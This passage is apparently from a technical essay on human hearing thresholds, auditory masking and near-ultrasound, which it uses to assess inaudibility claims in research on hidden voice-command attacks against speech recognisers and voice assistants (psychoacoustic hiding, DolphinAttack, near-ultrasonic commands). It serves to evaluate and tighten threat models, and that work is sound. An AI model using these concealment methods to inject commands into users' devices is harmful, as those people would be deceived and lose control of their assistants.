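How much lower is the subject of another standard, ISO's *Acoustics — Statistical distribution of hearing thresholds of otologically normal persons* (2012), or ISO 28961. Below 10 kHz it treats individual thresholds as following a bell curve,

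P = T + zσ

where T is the published threshold, σ the standard deviation at that frequency, and z the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the chosen percentage of listeners. The standard deviation is 4.0 dB at 100 Hz, 4.3 dB at 1 kHz and 4.9 dB at 4 kHz. In ISO's own example, one listener in ten has a threshold below about −3 dB SPL at 1 kHz.

The 100 Hz component in the earlier example, at 20 dB SPL, is 1.6 standard deviations below the published threshold, so the formula predicts that about 5% of young people with normal hearing would detect it at least half the time. ISO proposes this kind of calculation for estimating how many people might hear an unwanted noise from a machine. According to the standard, the results are less certain at the extremes, so a claim that only one person in a thousand could hear a sound would need its own evidence.

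Outside this carefully screened group, people differ more. *Psychoacoustics* notes that a person's threshold at a particular frequency can be 20 dB above or below the mean and still count as normal. Sensitivity declines with age, mostly at high frequencies, where differences between people are also larger. An experimenter who tests a high-pitched sound only on middle-aged colleagues may wrongly conclude that younger people can't hear it either.

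### Headphones and household noise

The published thresholds for pure tones apply to someone listening with both ears, facing a loudspeaker in a space without echoes. Researchers measure the sound level with the listener absent, at the point where the centre of the head would be. For headphones, they measure the pressure near the eardrum or in a device that imitates the ear, often for one ear at a time. Listening with two ears instead of one lowers the threshold by about 2 dB on average.

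Reference works disagree because of these differences. Hearing Review's *Back to Basics* (2016) mentions thresholds of 7, 3 and 0 dB SPL at 1 kHz and attributes the spread to the measurement method and the type of sound. ISO says its loudspeaker and earphone values should not be compared directly. The error from doing so would be largest around 3 kHz, where the ear's resonance makes the level at the eardrum up to 15 dB higher than the level in the room.

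Echoes also affect the hearing threshold. At 8 kHz, it is 12.6 dB SPL for a tone heard from straight ahead without echoes, but 6.8 dB SPL for narrow bands of noise that arrive equally from all directions. An ordinary living room is between these two conditions, so using the echo-free figure there could produce an error of several decibels.

Room noise usually has a larger effect, making sounds harder to hear. The effect depends mainly on how much of the noise is close in frequency to the sound, because the ear filters out much of the rest. *Psychoacoustics* gives the width of the relevant band as about 132 Hz for a 1 kHz tone. If a steady noise of 40 dB SPL were spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz, roughly 22 dB of it would fall in that band, and the tone would have to reach around 20 dB SPL to be heard, rather than the 2.4 needed in silence. This is a rough estimate because household noise is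 rarely even. It tends to be stronger at low frequencies, so a refrigerator may cover a 100 Hz hum but leave a 4 kHz whistle clearly audible. The noise also stops when the refrigerator switches off, and a listener wearing closed headphones may hear very little of it.

### What a loudness limit has to state

Whether a sound is inaudible depends on the sound pressure at the listener's ears, which an audio file alone doesn't determine. A threat model therefore needs a limit that gives the level in dB SPL at the listener's position for each frequency, the sound's duration, and the playback level. The playback level should be the highest that the threat model allows, because a typical one would leave out every user who turns the volume up. The limit also has to specify the background noise, whether people listen through headphones or a loudspeaker, who the listeners are, and how often they may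 detect the sound before it stops counting as inaudible.

For a single steady tone, such a limit might require that no more than one in ten people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing detect the tone on at least half of their attempts. Each listener would face the loudspeaker in a quiet, echo-free room, with the recording's peaks reaching 70 dB SPL at the listener's head. The 4 kHz component in the example fails this test by a wide margin. The 100 Hz component passes, since about one listener in twenty would detect it that often, but raising the volume by 2 dB would make it fail.

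## When does one sound hide another?

A perturbation usually plays along with the recording that the attacker altered, and speech or music in that recording may hide a sound that anyone would hear in a quiet room. Hearing scientists call this effect masking. The louder sound is the masker, the second sound is the probe, and the masking threshold is the level below which listeners can't detect the probe because the masker is present.

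Masking can make noise inaudible at an SNR of only 13 dB, with a twentieth of the recording's power, if the noise's spectrum follows that of the recording. *Perceptual Modelling for Low-Rate Audio Coding* (Cave, 2002) mentions this effect, which engineers call the "13 dB miracle". Yet the 4 kHz tone in the earlier example was 50 dB below the recording's peaks and still easy to hear in quiet. Audibility depends on where the energy lies in frequency and time, so a single ratio, like other simple measures of distortion, is a poor guide to what people hear.

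### Critical bands

The inner ear sorts sound by frequency. Sound sets off a wave that travels along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue inside the cochlea. The wave peaks at a place that depends on the frequency, near the cochlea's entrance for high sounds and near the far end for low ones. Each place on the membrane therefore responds mainly to its own band of frequencies, and neighbouring bands overlap.

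Harvey Fletcher measured the width of these bands in 1940. He played a tone in the middle of a band of noise and gradually widened the band without changing the noise's power per hertz. At first the tone had to get louder to stay audible, because the added noise helped mask it. Past a certain width, which Fletcher called the critical bandwidth, adding more noise made hardly any difference. According to Painter and Spanias, the critical bandwidth is about 100 Hz for bands centred below 500 Hz and about 20% of the centre frequency for higher ones.

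Cave's table gives a width of 160 Hz for the band around 1 kHz. The 132 Hz used earlier for the same frequency is the equivalent rectangular bandwidth, a newer measure that gives narrower bands at low frequencies.

The Bark scale counts critical bands from the bottom of the hearing range, so that a distance of one Bark is one critical band. About 25 bands cover everything people hear. The usual conversion from a frequency f in hertz is

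z = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan((f/7500)²)

with the angles in radians. A step from 1 to 1.2 kHz is a little over one Bark, while a step from 10 to 10.2 kHz is less than a tenth of one.

People can't hear a faint tone inside a band that already contains a much louder sound. One explanation is that the tone adds too little. In Cave's example, a band of noise at 40 dB SPL and a tone at 20 dB SPL are together only 0.04 dB stronger than the noise alone, a change too small for the ear to register. The acoustician Eberhard Zwicker proposed that listeners need a change of about 1 dB somewhere along the membrane. By that rule, the tone becomes audible when it is about 6 dB weaker than the noise. Another explanation is that the louder sound suppresses the nerve's response to the tone, an effect that is much harder to predict. Cave reports that both may contribute.

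### Masking spreads upwards

A masker also raises the threshold in neighbouring bands, especially those above it. This is probably because the travelling wave of a low-pitched sound passes and disturbs the places that respond to higher frequencies before it reaches the place that responds to its own. The wave dies away quickly beyond that point, so it has little effect on the places that respond to lower frequencies.

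Engineers often draw masking as a lopsided triangle. In the version Painter and Spanias describe, the masking falls by 25 dB for each Bark below the masker but by only 10 dB for each Bark above it. The upper slope gets shallower as the masker gets louder, so a loud bass note masks much higher sounds than a soft one does.

### Tones are poor maskers of noise

How much a sound hides also depends on whether it is a tone or noise. Painter and Spanias compare two measurements with maskers at 80 dB SPL. A narrow band of noise just masked a tone in the middle of the band that was 4 dB quieter (76 dB SPL), while a tone masked a narrow band of noise only if the noise was at least 24 dB quieter (56 dB SPL or below).

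This difference matters because perturbations are often noise-like, while a held vowel or a flute note is close to a set of tones. Cave describes experiments by the hearing scientist Brian Moore and colleagues that suggest a reason for the difference. When the masker was a pure tone, listeners detected a noise probe at levels up to 15 to 20 dB lower than a tonal probe near the same frequency. A pure tone is steady, so the listeners could hear its level waver when noise was added.

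Listeners can also tell that something is there without hearing the probe itself, because two tones played together can produce other audible cues. If the tones are close in frequency, their sum beats, growing louder and softer at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. The ear can also produce tones that neither source is playing.

### Just before and just after

A loud sound can also mask fainter sounds shortly before it starts and after it stops. After it stops, it continues to hide them for 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on how strong and how long it was, partly because the membrane keeps vibrating and the nerve needs time to recover. Cave reports that this masking is always gone after 100 to 200 milliseconds, however strong it was at the start, so it fades faster after a louder masker.

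A loud sound can also hide one that came just before it. Researchers have suggested that the brain processes strong sounds faster, or that the ear averages over short stretches of time. Painter and Spanias say the effect is significant for only 1 to 2 milliseconds, and cite a measurement in which the threshold 2 milliseconds before the loud sound was 25 dB lower than during it. Cave cites 20 milliseconds before the loud sound as the earliest point at which any effect appears. Studies disagree about the duration, partly because the result depends on how much practice the listeners have had.

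### The MPEG-1 model

To make a file smaller, an audio encoder stores parts of the sound less precisely. This adds noise, which the encoder tries to keep below the masking threshold, so it has to calculate that threshold automatically. The best-known method comes from MPEG-1, the family of standards that includes MP3. Its annex "Psychoacoustic models" (ISO/IEC, 1993) describes two models, though encoders are free to use others. The example here uses model 1, the simpler of the two, although the standard recommends model 2 for MP3.

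Model 1 first cuts the recording into frames of about 12 milliseconds and measures each frame's energy at each frequency. It converts these values to dB SPL by assuming a playback level. It then treats any peak that exceeds its neighbours by at least 7 dB as a tonal masker, and everything left over in a critical band as a single noise masker. Finally, it drops any masker below the absolute threshold and keeps only the stronger of any two within half a Bark of each other.

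Each remaining masker gets a threshold of its own. The formulas are easiest to read in Debian's *psycho_1.c*, a file from the open-source encoder tooLAME. For a masker with level L, in dB SPL, at position z on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of Δz Bark is

T = L − k − s

where k depends on the type of masker and s on the distance. The values of k are

k = 6.025 + 0.275z for a tone

k = 2.025 + 0.175z for noise

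and s has four parts:

| Position of the probe | Reduction s, in dB |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 Bark below the masker | 0.4L + 6 + 17(\|Δz\| − 1) |
| Up to 1 Bark below | (0.4L + 6) × \|Δz\| |
| Up to 1 Bark above | 17Δz |
| 1 to 8 Bark above | 17 + (Δz − 1)(17 − 0.15L) |

Outside this range, the model counts no masking at all. The 0.15L in the last row makes the upper slope shallower for louder maskers.

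Finally, the model adds up the powers of all the individual thresholds Tᵢ and of the threshold in quiet, T_q:

T_total = 10 log₁₀(10^(T_q/10) + Σ 10^(Tᵢ/10))

A probe in a silent passage therefore faces the ordinary absolute threshold, and one under loud music faces whatever the music adds to it.

### A worked example with two tones

Take a 1 kHz tone at 70 dB SPL as the masker. How loud can a 1.2 kHz tone be before people hear it?

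On the Bark scale, the masker is at 8.51 and the probe at 9.70, so Δz is 1.19. The masker is a tone, which makes k = 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51, or about 8.4 dB. The probe is between 1 and 8 Bark above the masker, so s = 17 + 0.19 × (17 − 0.15 × 70), or about 18.2 dB. The threshold is then

70 − 8.4 − 18.2 = 43.4 dB SPL

Terhardt's formula gives a threshold in quiet of 2.7 dB SPL at 1.2 kHz. Including this threshold changes the total by less than a thousandth of a decibel. The masker therefore raises the threshold by about 41 dB, and under the model, a probe as loud as the background murmur of a quiet conversation would go unheard. An actual encoder's figure may differ by a decibel or so because it uses a fixed grid of frequencies.

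The same arithmetic gives the thresholds for other probes, and for a masker 20 dB louder:

| Probe | Threshold in quiet | With the masker at 70 dB SPL | With the masker at 90 dB SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 4.2 dB SPL | 21.4 dB SPL | 33.4 dB SPL |
| 1.2 kHz | 2.7 dB SPL | 43.4 dB SPL | 64.0 dB SPL |
| 3 kHz | −4.6 dB SPL | 5.5 dB SPL | 43.3 dB SPL |

A 1 kHz masker raises the hearing threshold 22 dB more at 1.2 kHz than at 800 Hz, although both frequencies are 200 Hz away from it. Raising the masker's level by 20 dB raises the threshold at 3 kHz by 38 dB.

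At frequencies below the masker's, the masking threshold rises more slowly than the masker's level, so turning up the volume can make a masked sound audible. Suppose a masker plays at 70 dB SPL and an 800 Hz probe plays at 20 dB SPL, just under its threshold of 21.4 dB SPL. Turning the volume up by 20 dB raises the masker to 90 dB SPL and the probe to 40 dB SPL, but it raises the threshold to only 33.4 dB SPL. The model now predicts that people will hear the probe, even though the recording and the ratio between the two tones haven't changed.

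### A compression tool as a security limit

Some research on hidden commands uses this kind of calculation as a limit and counts a perturbation below the masking threshold as inaudible. Model 1 can set that threshold too high or too low, and which error matters depends on what the limit is for. A threshold that is too high can't guarantee that people won't hear the perturbation. One that is too low underestimates what an attacker could hide, and a defence that uses it to choose which sounds to strip out may miss some that people can't hear.

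The calculated threshold is probably too high where a tone has to hide noise. For a 1 kHz tone at 80 dB SPL, the formulas put the threshold at the tone's own frequency at 71.6 dB SPL, but Painter and Spanias cite a measured threshold of 56 dB SPL for a narrow band of noise. This error matters less in an encoder because it doesn't use the peak of the curve. The code from Debian takes the lowest threshold in each of 32 wide slices of the spectrum and tries to keep all the noise in that slice below it, which leaves a wide margin near the masker. A researcher who applies the curve frequency by frequency loses that margin.

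Sudden sounds cause a different error. If a drumbeat falls near the end of a 12-millisecond frame, it dominates the calculation for the whole frame, including the near-silence at the start. But the beat masks much only in the last millisecond or two before it. The result is pre-echo, a faint smear of noise before a sharp sound. Later models include checks against it.

The model also treats each frequency separately, although listeners combine evidence across frequencies and over time. As with the absolute threshold, a perturbation slightly below the masking threshold everywhere might therefore be audible as a whole. Van de Par, Kohlrausch and Heusdens built a model that combines this evidence (*A Perceptual Model for Sinusoidal Audio Coding Based on Spectral Integration*, 2005). In their listening tests, people clearly preferred it to the MPEG-1 model, and it needed over 20% fewer components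 for the same quality. Those tests concerned compression, so they don't show how much better the newer model would predict whether people hear an attack.

In other cases, model 1 underestimates masking. Adding two equally effective maskers by power raises the threshold by 3 dB, but when the psychologist David Green tested a tone with a band of noise in 1967, it rose by 9 to 13 dB. Green attributed this to each masker disrupting the cue that listeners had used to detect the probe against the other. Later work found that this extra masking doesn't always occur. Two bands of noise masked more together than expected only if their levels fluctuated independently, and when the levels rose and fell together, listeners sometimes heard the probe more easily. Model 1 also ignores the masking that lingers after a loud sound. In addition, the tooLAME code lowers the threshold in quiet by 12 dB at higher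 bit rates, which is a sensible precaution for a music encoder with bits to spare but doesn't reflect how people hear.

An attack sound set to the calculated threshold may therefore be audible in one passage and quieter than necessary in the next. Such errors matter less in audio compression, where the worst outcome is usually a song that sounds slightly rough.

#### Whose ears, and how loud?

Every version of the model has to assume a playback level, and Cave lists maximum levels of 86.9, 92 and 96 dB SPL for three well-known masking models. The assumption matters because a change of volume can uncover a sound that was below the threshold, as the example with the 800 Hz probe shows. Cave also points out that the level the software calculates for a band can shift by 3 dB when the frequency resolution halves, even though nothing has changed for the listener.

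The curves are also averages over many people, because the amount of masking can differ noticeably from person to person. ISO's figures for the absolute threshold include the spread between listeners, but model 1 produces only a single number. Nobody can therefore use it to check a requirement that no more than one listener in ten may detect a sound.

The code analyses each channel of a stereo recording separately, but people compare the sounds reaching their two ears. When the difference between the ears is not the same for the masker and the probe, as may happen if they come from different directions, listeners can detect the probe at levels up to about 15 dB lower at low frequencies, but only 2 or 3 dB lower at high ones. This hardly affects a perturbation mixed into the recording that masks it, but it could matter a great deal to an attacker who relies on somebody else's television to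 mask a sound from a separate loudspeaker.

#### Noise that nobody chose

The noise in a compressed file is a by-product of rounding that carries no message and roughly follows the sound that hides it. An attacker's perturbation is deliberate and may have the rhythm and changing pitch of speech. Moore's listeners heard noise under a steady tone because the noise fluctuated, so it would be rash to apply a threshold for steady noise to a sound that fluctuates as much as speech. Most of the experiments behind these models used simple tones and bands of noise. In 2002, Cave found too little data to model masking adequately in sounds as complicated as speech and music.

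The purpose of listening differs too. Someone enjoying a compressed song has no reason to listen for the noise, whereas a reviewer who suspects an attack may replay the recording or compare it with the original. Still, engineers call a compressed recording transparent only if even a sensitive listener can't tell it from the original. They use the masking model to work toward that standard, but rely on listening tests to establish that a recording meets it.

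### What listeners reported in 2018 and 2019

Two studies relied mainly on masking to claim that people wouldn't notice a hidden command. Both attacked speech recognisers, which have no safety training, so their results are evidence about whether a command can be hidden, but not about whether an assistant would refuse it.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) reported success in up to 98% of cases and described the altered audio as barely distinguishable from the original. Twenty-two listeners, none of them native English speakers, sat in a soundproof chamber with headphones and typed out what they heard. They could replay each clip as often as they liked, and got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, a negligible difference. None of them transcribed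 the hidden command. The few words that matched it were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which also occurred in the original sentence. When the researchers played the perturbation by itself, nobody recognised any speech.

This is good evidence that the command was unintelligible, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that it was not "audible". A second test is more relevant to audibility. Listeners rated recordings of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100 while comparing them with the original, and the researchers kept the results of 27 of the 30 participants. Altered versions that took masking into account scored significantly higher than those that ignored it. Still, listeners normally rated the original higher than any altered version, so they could evidently hear a difference. The exception was one recording of birds, whose altered versions often scored over 80,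 close to the original. Schönherr and colleagues reply that a victim wouldn't normally have the original to compare. That is a fair reason to think the sound would go unnoticed or seem unsuspicious, but it doesn't show that the sound is inaudible.

A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tested audibility more directly in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They recruited 80 people online, dropped three who failed simple check questions, and asked the rest to use headphones. Each participant answered one kind of question about 20 clips or pairs of clips, and could replay them. For comparison, the study included a 2018 attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that did not use masking.

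| What listeners had to judge | Unaltered audio | Attack by Qin and colleagues | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip contains background noise | 19% said yes | 23% said yes | 66% said yes |
| Which of two clips is the original | 50% expected by chance | 66% chose correctly | 82% chose correctly |
| Two clips are identical | 85% said yes | 76% said yes | 24% said yes |

The improvement over the earlier attack is large in every row. On the noise question, the gap between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. Qin and colleagues consider this question the most representative of a real attack because the victim hears only one version, and their result is strong for that victim.

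The listening results don't support the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title, though. The paper defines an imperceptible attack as one that people can't tell apart from the original, but people who heard both chose the right one 66% of the time. Corrected for guessing, that means they heard the change in about 32% of trials. A similar correction, allowing for people who hear differences between identical clips, gives about 11% for the last question and 5% for the first. The detection rate for one attack therefore varies sixfold with the question, and all three rates are below the 50% that conventionally marks a threshold. An author could truthfully call the average perturbation "below threshold" even though listeners picked it out well above chance. The averages also don't show whether every clip had a faint flaw or a third of them had an obvious one.

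Listeners also improved with practice, doing significantly better in the second half of the session than in the first, though only by about 3%. They had heard about 20 examples, and nobody had told them what to listen for. A reviewer with a day to spend on one recording might improve more.

The attack was much harder to hide once it had to work despite room echoes. The version in the table never succeeded in simulated rooms. Qin and colleagues made another version, also using masking, that succeeded there about half the time, and they repeated the listening tests. Listeners reported noise in 83% of answers, against 6% for clean audio, and those who heard both versions picked out the original 89% of the time. The researchers call such clips significantly easier to distinguish from clean audio. All of these listeners used headphones, so the results are for audio that had not been played across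 a real room.

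## Where does hearing end and ultrasound begin?

Masking hides one sound behind another. Other attacks use sound so high-pitched that supposedly nobody can hear it, even in a silent room. The upper limit of human hearing is usually given as 20 kHz, and many people call anything above that "ultrasound". But a threat model can't define inaudibility with that number alone, because some people hear tones well above 20 kHz, most people over 40 can't hear some tones well below it, and the level matters as much as the frequency.

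### A round number

Authorities disagree about where ultrasound starts. Leighton's 2015 review, *Are some people suffering as a result of increasing mass exposure*, found lower limits of 10, 15, 16, 18 and 20 kHz. In *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues (2022) describe a growing consensus among researchers on 17.8 kHz and say the public widely believes the limit is 20 kHz. Neither figure is based on measurements of hearing. Acousticians divide the spectrum into bands a third of an octave wide, and 17.8 kHz is the lower edge of the band centred on 20 kHz.

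The ear has no sharp upper frequency limit. Leighton, Lineton and colleagues (2020), in *Public Exposure to Airborne Ultrasound and Very High Frequency Sound*, give two reasons why sensitivity fades. The middle ear transmits less sound as frequency rises, and very high frequencies begin to exceed the highest one at which the basilar membrane naturally vibrates. A listener therefore needs more and more sound pressure to hear the sound, until the level becomes unsafe to test.

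Near-ultrasound is sound from about 16 to 20 kHz or slightly above, which only some people can hear. True ultrasound is too high for anyone to hear through the air because of the physiology of the ear. Whether near-ultrasound is inaudible depends on how loud it is and on the listeners' age and individual hearing.

### How loud must a very high tone be?

The most useful measurements come from Kühler, Weichenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Does airborne ultrasound lead to activation of the auditory cortex?* They played tones through an earphone to 26 adults aged 19 to 33 with healthy ears. In each trial, the tone played in one of two intervals, and listeners had to say which one or say that they weren't sure.

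| Frequency | Lowest threshold (dB SPL) | Median threshold (dB SPL) | Listeners with a measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kHz | 18.1 | 32.9 | 26 |
| 15.75 kHz | 23.5 | 59.3 | 26 |
| 16.95 kHz | 35.4 | 75.1 | 26 |
| 19.1 kHz | 59.6 | 98.5 | 24 |
| 20.7 kHz | 84.1 | 109 | 21 |
| 21.5 kHz | 96.5 | 105 | 8 |
| 22.4 kHz | 101 | 106 | 8 |
| 24.2 kHz | 109 | 110 | 3 |

Between 14 and 19.1 kHz, the median hearing threshold rises by almost 66 dB, so a typical young adult needs nearly four million times as much power to hear the higher tone. The median appears to fall between 20.7 and 21.5 kHz only because it excludes people who heard nothing, who by then were most of the group.

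Other laboratories have also found that people can hear tones above 20 kHz at high levels. Ashihara, Kurakata and colleagues (2006), in *Hearing threshold for pure tones above 20 kHz*, found listeners who could hear 24 kHz at 88 dB SPL or more, but obtained no thresholds at 26 kHz and above. Omata, Ashihara and colleagues report a lowest threshold of 80 dB at 22 kHz. Weichenberger and colleagues screened 21 volunteers and found that 15 could reliably detect tones above 20 kHz at 125 dB SPL or less. They also cite earlier work that measured thresholds up to 28 kHz.

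The upper limit of hearing therefore rises with the sound level. For the most sensitive listeners in the 2019 group, a tone at 50 dB SPL would become inaudible between 17 and 19 kHz, and a tone at 70 dB SPL between 19.1 and 20.7 kHz. At 110 dB SPL, which is 100,000 times the power of ordinary conversation, a few people would still hear a tone at 24 kHz.

Terhardt's formula is unreliable in this region. At 19.1 kHz it gives a threshold of 133 dB SPL, which is 35 dB above the measured median and 74 dB above the lowest threshold in the group. A researcher who used it to call a near-ultrasonic sound inaudible could be wrong about most young adults.

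Brain scans can't settle the matter either. Kühler and colleagues scanned the listeners with the best high-frequency hearing while playing tones 5 dB above each person's threshold. The listeners often reported hearing the tones, but neither of two scanning methods detected activity in the auditory cortex except in response to a louder comparison tone at 14 kHz. A scan that detects no response is therefore poor evidence that a sound is inaudible. Weichenberger and colleagues later found more activity in one frontal region when a 21.5 kHz tone was below the hearing threshold than when it was above. Neither condition differed significantly from silence, though, so this is weak evidence that unheard ultrasound affects the brain. Even if it does, the sound is still inaudible, because "inaudible" refers to what a listener senses.

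### Who loses the high notes

Age probably affects the upper limit of hearing more than any other trait of the listener. In *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021) tested both ears of 162 adults and recorded the share of ears that responded to each tone.

| Age | Ears tested | 14 kHz | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
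| 21–30 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| 31–40 | 50 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 41–50 | 88 | 79.5% | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 78 | 59.0% | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 62 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

The study's participants probably heard better than the general population, because it excluded anyone who smoked, drank, had worked in noise or had a family history of hearing loss. Someone who responded to a tone might still not hear it at an everyday level. Among people in their forties who heard 16 kHz at all, the median threshold was 55 dB HL (decibels relative to a reference for healthy young ears). According to *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, which used the same model of headphones, that is about 110 dB SPL. Ears that didn't respond to the loudest tone tested might still have responded to a louder one.

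The loss reaches lower frequencies later in life. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in older adults* covers 334 people aged 60 and over, chosen partly because they responded to at least three very high tones. More than 93% of their ears responded at frequencies up to 11.25 kHz, but the share fell at 12.5 and 14 kHz.

Flaherty and Monson (2023) note that children hear very high tones better than adults do, and that the decline starts as early as late adolescence. Leighton cites figures showing that one in twenty people aged 5 to 19 has a threshold at 20 kHz that is 60 dB lower than the median for people in their thirties. Age is still an imperfect guide, because one in twenty people in their forties is at least 20 dB more sensitive at that frequency than the average person ten years younger.

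Hearing thresholds within a single age group also vary far more at 20 kHz than at ordinary pitches. Leighton and colleagues report from the same data that, among people in their twenties, 85 dB separates the most sensitive 5% from the least sensitive 5% at 20 kHz. The standard deviation in ISO 28961 implies a corresponding gap of about 14 dB at 1 kHz. The median threshold, which summarizes hearing reasonably well at 1 kHz, is therefore nearly useless as a summary at 20 kHz.

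Young people are the most likely to hear near-ultrasound, but they are also the hardest to test. The study that used the same headphones limited teenagers to about 80 dB SPL at 14 and 16 kHz because nobody knows how louder tones affect developing ears. For the same reason, data on children at high sound levels will probably remain scarce.

### A tone in a classroom

In September 2019, a teacher near Seattle wrote to Timothy Leighton, an acoustician at the University of Southampton. Her pupils, aged 14 to 18, complained that a high-pitched sound in the classroom gave them headaches. Teachers, administrators and maintenance workers heard nothing. At Leighton's suggestion, she made a recording with a smartphone app, which showed a steady tone at just over 18 kHz. Two maintenance men used the same app to trace the tone to a faulty motion sensor for the lights, which should have been working at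 40 kHz. The pupils noticed as soon as the men removed it.

The pupils' discomfort was not unusual. Leighton and colleagues explain that people who can hear such sounds often find them extremely unpleasant at only 10 or 20 dB above their threshold. At ordinary pitches, a sound can rise well above the threshold before it bothers anyone. The range between audible and unpleasant is much narrower for near-ultrasound, so an attack that relied on it might go unnoticed by most people and badly annoy a few.

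Those few may have trouble convincing anyone else. People who complained about high-pitched sounds in public places met disbelief from family, colleagues and doctors who couldn't hear them. Yet such sounds are common. Leighton measured 94 dB SPL in the 20 kHz band at a table in a railway station's food hall, 77 dB in the toilets of a swimming pool and 63 dB in a museum. The likely sources in the station and museum were public-address loudspeakers, many of which emit a tone near 20 kHz so that the system can check they still work. Some shops also install devices that emit high-pitched sound to drive teenagers away without disturbing older customers. A listener who hears a strange high tone may therefore assume it has a harmless source, so the tone could be audible without raising suspicion.

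Some people blame ultrasound that they can't hear for their symptoms. The Southampton group tested this in a double-blind experiment that compared 20 minutes of a 20 kHz tone, set at least 15 dB below each person's hearing threshold, with 20 minutes of no tone. The tone produced no ill effects, and participants couldn't tell which session was which. They reported slightly more symptoms when they wrongly believed that they were being exposed. The experiment is a good model for testing inaudibility claims in threat models at these frequencies, because the researchers measured each listener's threshold instead of assuming that a 20 kHz tone would be inaudible.

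### What comes out of the loudspeaker

When a loudspeaker plays several high frequencies together, it can add lower ones that aren't in the audio file. People may hear these lower frequencies even if the intended sound is too high for them to hear.

Kiryu and Ashihara (2001), in *Detection threshold for tones above 22 kHz*, asked people to distinguish a complex tone with components above 22 kHz from the same tone without them. Everyone could do so when a single loudspeaker played the whole sound, but nobody could when the researchers split it among six loudspeakers to reduce the interaction between frequencies. With the single loudspeaker, the listeners had apparently heard by-products it generated rather than the ultrasound itself.

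The same problem may explain some results from Japan. Ueda, Hanazaki and colleagues (2019), in *Auditory evaluation of very-high-frequency sounds radiated from the Japanese trains part2*, tested four students with a loudspeaker half a metre from their faces. Three heard a 22 kHz tone, one of them at 43 dB, which is 37 dB below the lowest threshold that Omata and colleagues found at that frequency. By-products or a calibration error seem more likely than exceptional hearing, and the paper reports no check for either problem. The same caution applies to an earlier experiment it mentions, in which all eight children heard tones up to 22 kHz.

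Better experiments rule out by-products. Kühler and colleagues filtered the signal and capped its level to keep any lower-pitched distortion below the group's lowest hearing threshold. Ashihara and colleagues repeated their measurements while playing a noise that covered the frequencies below 20 kHz. The noise would have hidden any by-products the listeners were relying on, but thresholds above 20 kHz changed by only a few decibels.

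Because of these by-products, an attack should be tested using the sound that reaches the ear. A file may have no content below 20 kHz and still make the loudspeaker emit a faint click or whistle. A recording made at the listener's position is better evidence if the microphone and recorder are accurate at these frequencies, but many are not. Leighton points out that a sound-level meter can read too low by any amount at 20 kHz and still meet the strictest international standard. The wavelength at 20 kHz is only about 1.7 cm, so reflections can make the level change noticeably when a listener moves their head slightly. A reading from a single spot could easily miss the loudest place in the room.

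### Hearing through bone

All of these limits apply to sound that arrives through the air. If a vibrating device touches the head, the skull carries the vibration to the inner ear, and people can hear ultrasound up to about 120 kHz, according to *Word Categorization of Vowel Durational Changes in Speech-Modulated Bone-Conducted Ultrasound*. The pitch resembles that of an ordinary sound between 8 and 16 kHz. *Perception Mechanism of Bone-Conducted Ultrasound and Its Clinical Use* (Nishimura, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) adds that even some profoundly deaf people can hear it, and that researchers have explored its use in hearing aids.

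A loudspeaker across the room doesn't create this effect, because the skin reflects most ultrasound that arrives through the air. But "humans cannot hear 40 kHz" is still false as a general statement, so a threat model that relies on it should specify that the sound travels through air and that nobody is touching the source.

### Voice commands that people don't hear

Some microphones register speech from sound that people do not hear, as DolphinAttack showed in an early demonstration against voice assistants in 2017. According to *Sirens' Whisper*, the early attacks used ultrasound and usually needed specialised equipment, while later ones used near-ultrasound, which consumer devices can play. The lower frequencies made the attacks more practical, but the limits of human hearing alone no longer guaranteed that nobody could hear them.

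*Sirens' Whisper* works between 17 and 22 kHz, but its threat model sets no maximum sound level and no age range for listeners. This band spans the supposed limit of human hearing, so whether someone hears a sound in it depends heavily on the sound's level and the listener's age.

Consider a tone in this band that reaches the listener at about 70 dB SPL. That is also the most that an international commission on radiation protection recommends for public exposure between 17.8 and 22.4 kHz. Set against the thresholds from 2019, the tone's audibility changes a great deal across the band:

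| Tone at 70 dB SPL | For the keenest listener | For the median listener |
|---|---|---|
| 16.95 kHz | 35 dB above threshold | 5 dB below threshold |
| 19.1 kHz | 10 dB above threshold | 29 dB below threshold |
| 20.7 kHz | 14 dB below threshold | 39 dB below threshold |

At the bottom of the band, young adults with the most sensitive hearing would hear the tone easily, while a typical young adult would just fail to hear it. Near 19 kHz, at least one of the 26 would still hear it, perhaps with some discomfort. By 20.7 kHz, none of them would. The claim that the tone is inaudible is therefore strong at the top of the band but weak at the bottom, unless everyone nearby is middle-aged.

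The comparison is approximate. An attack sound spreads its energy over a range of frequencies, so no single component would have the full 70 dB, although the ear may combine several of them. The thresholds were also measured with an earphone in one ear, so they don't correspond exactly to sound levels in a room. Participants in the study's own listening test couldn't distinguish the attack from background sound alone, which is more direct evidence that the attack is imperceptible, at least to listeners like them.

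### What a frequency cut-off can do

A frequency cut-off is attractive because anyone with a suitable microphone can check it, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same sound. Physiology also supports a cut-off if it is high enough. Weichenberger and colleagues cite measured hearing thresholds at frequencies up to 28 kHz. Above that, there is little reason to expect anyone to hear an airborne tone at a level plausible in a home.

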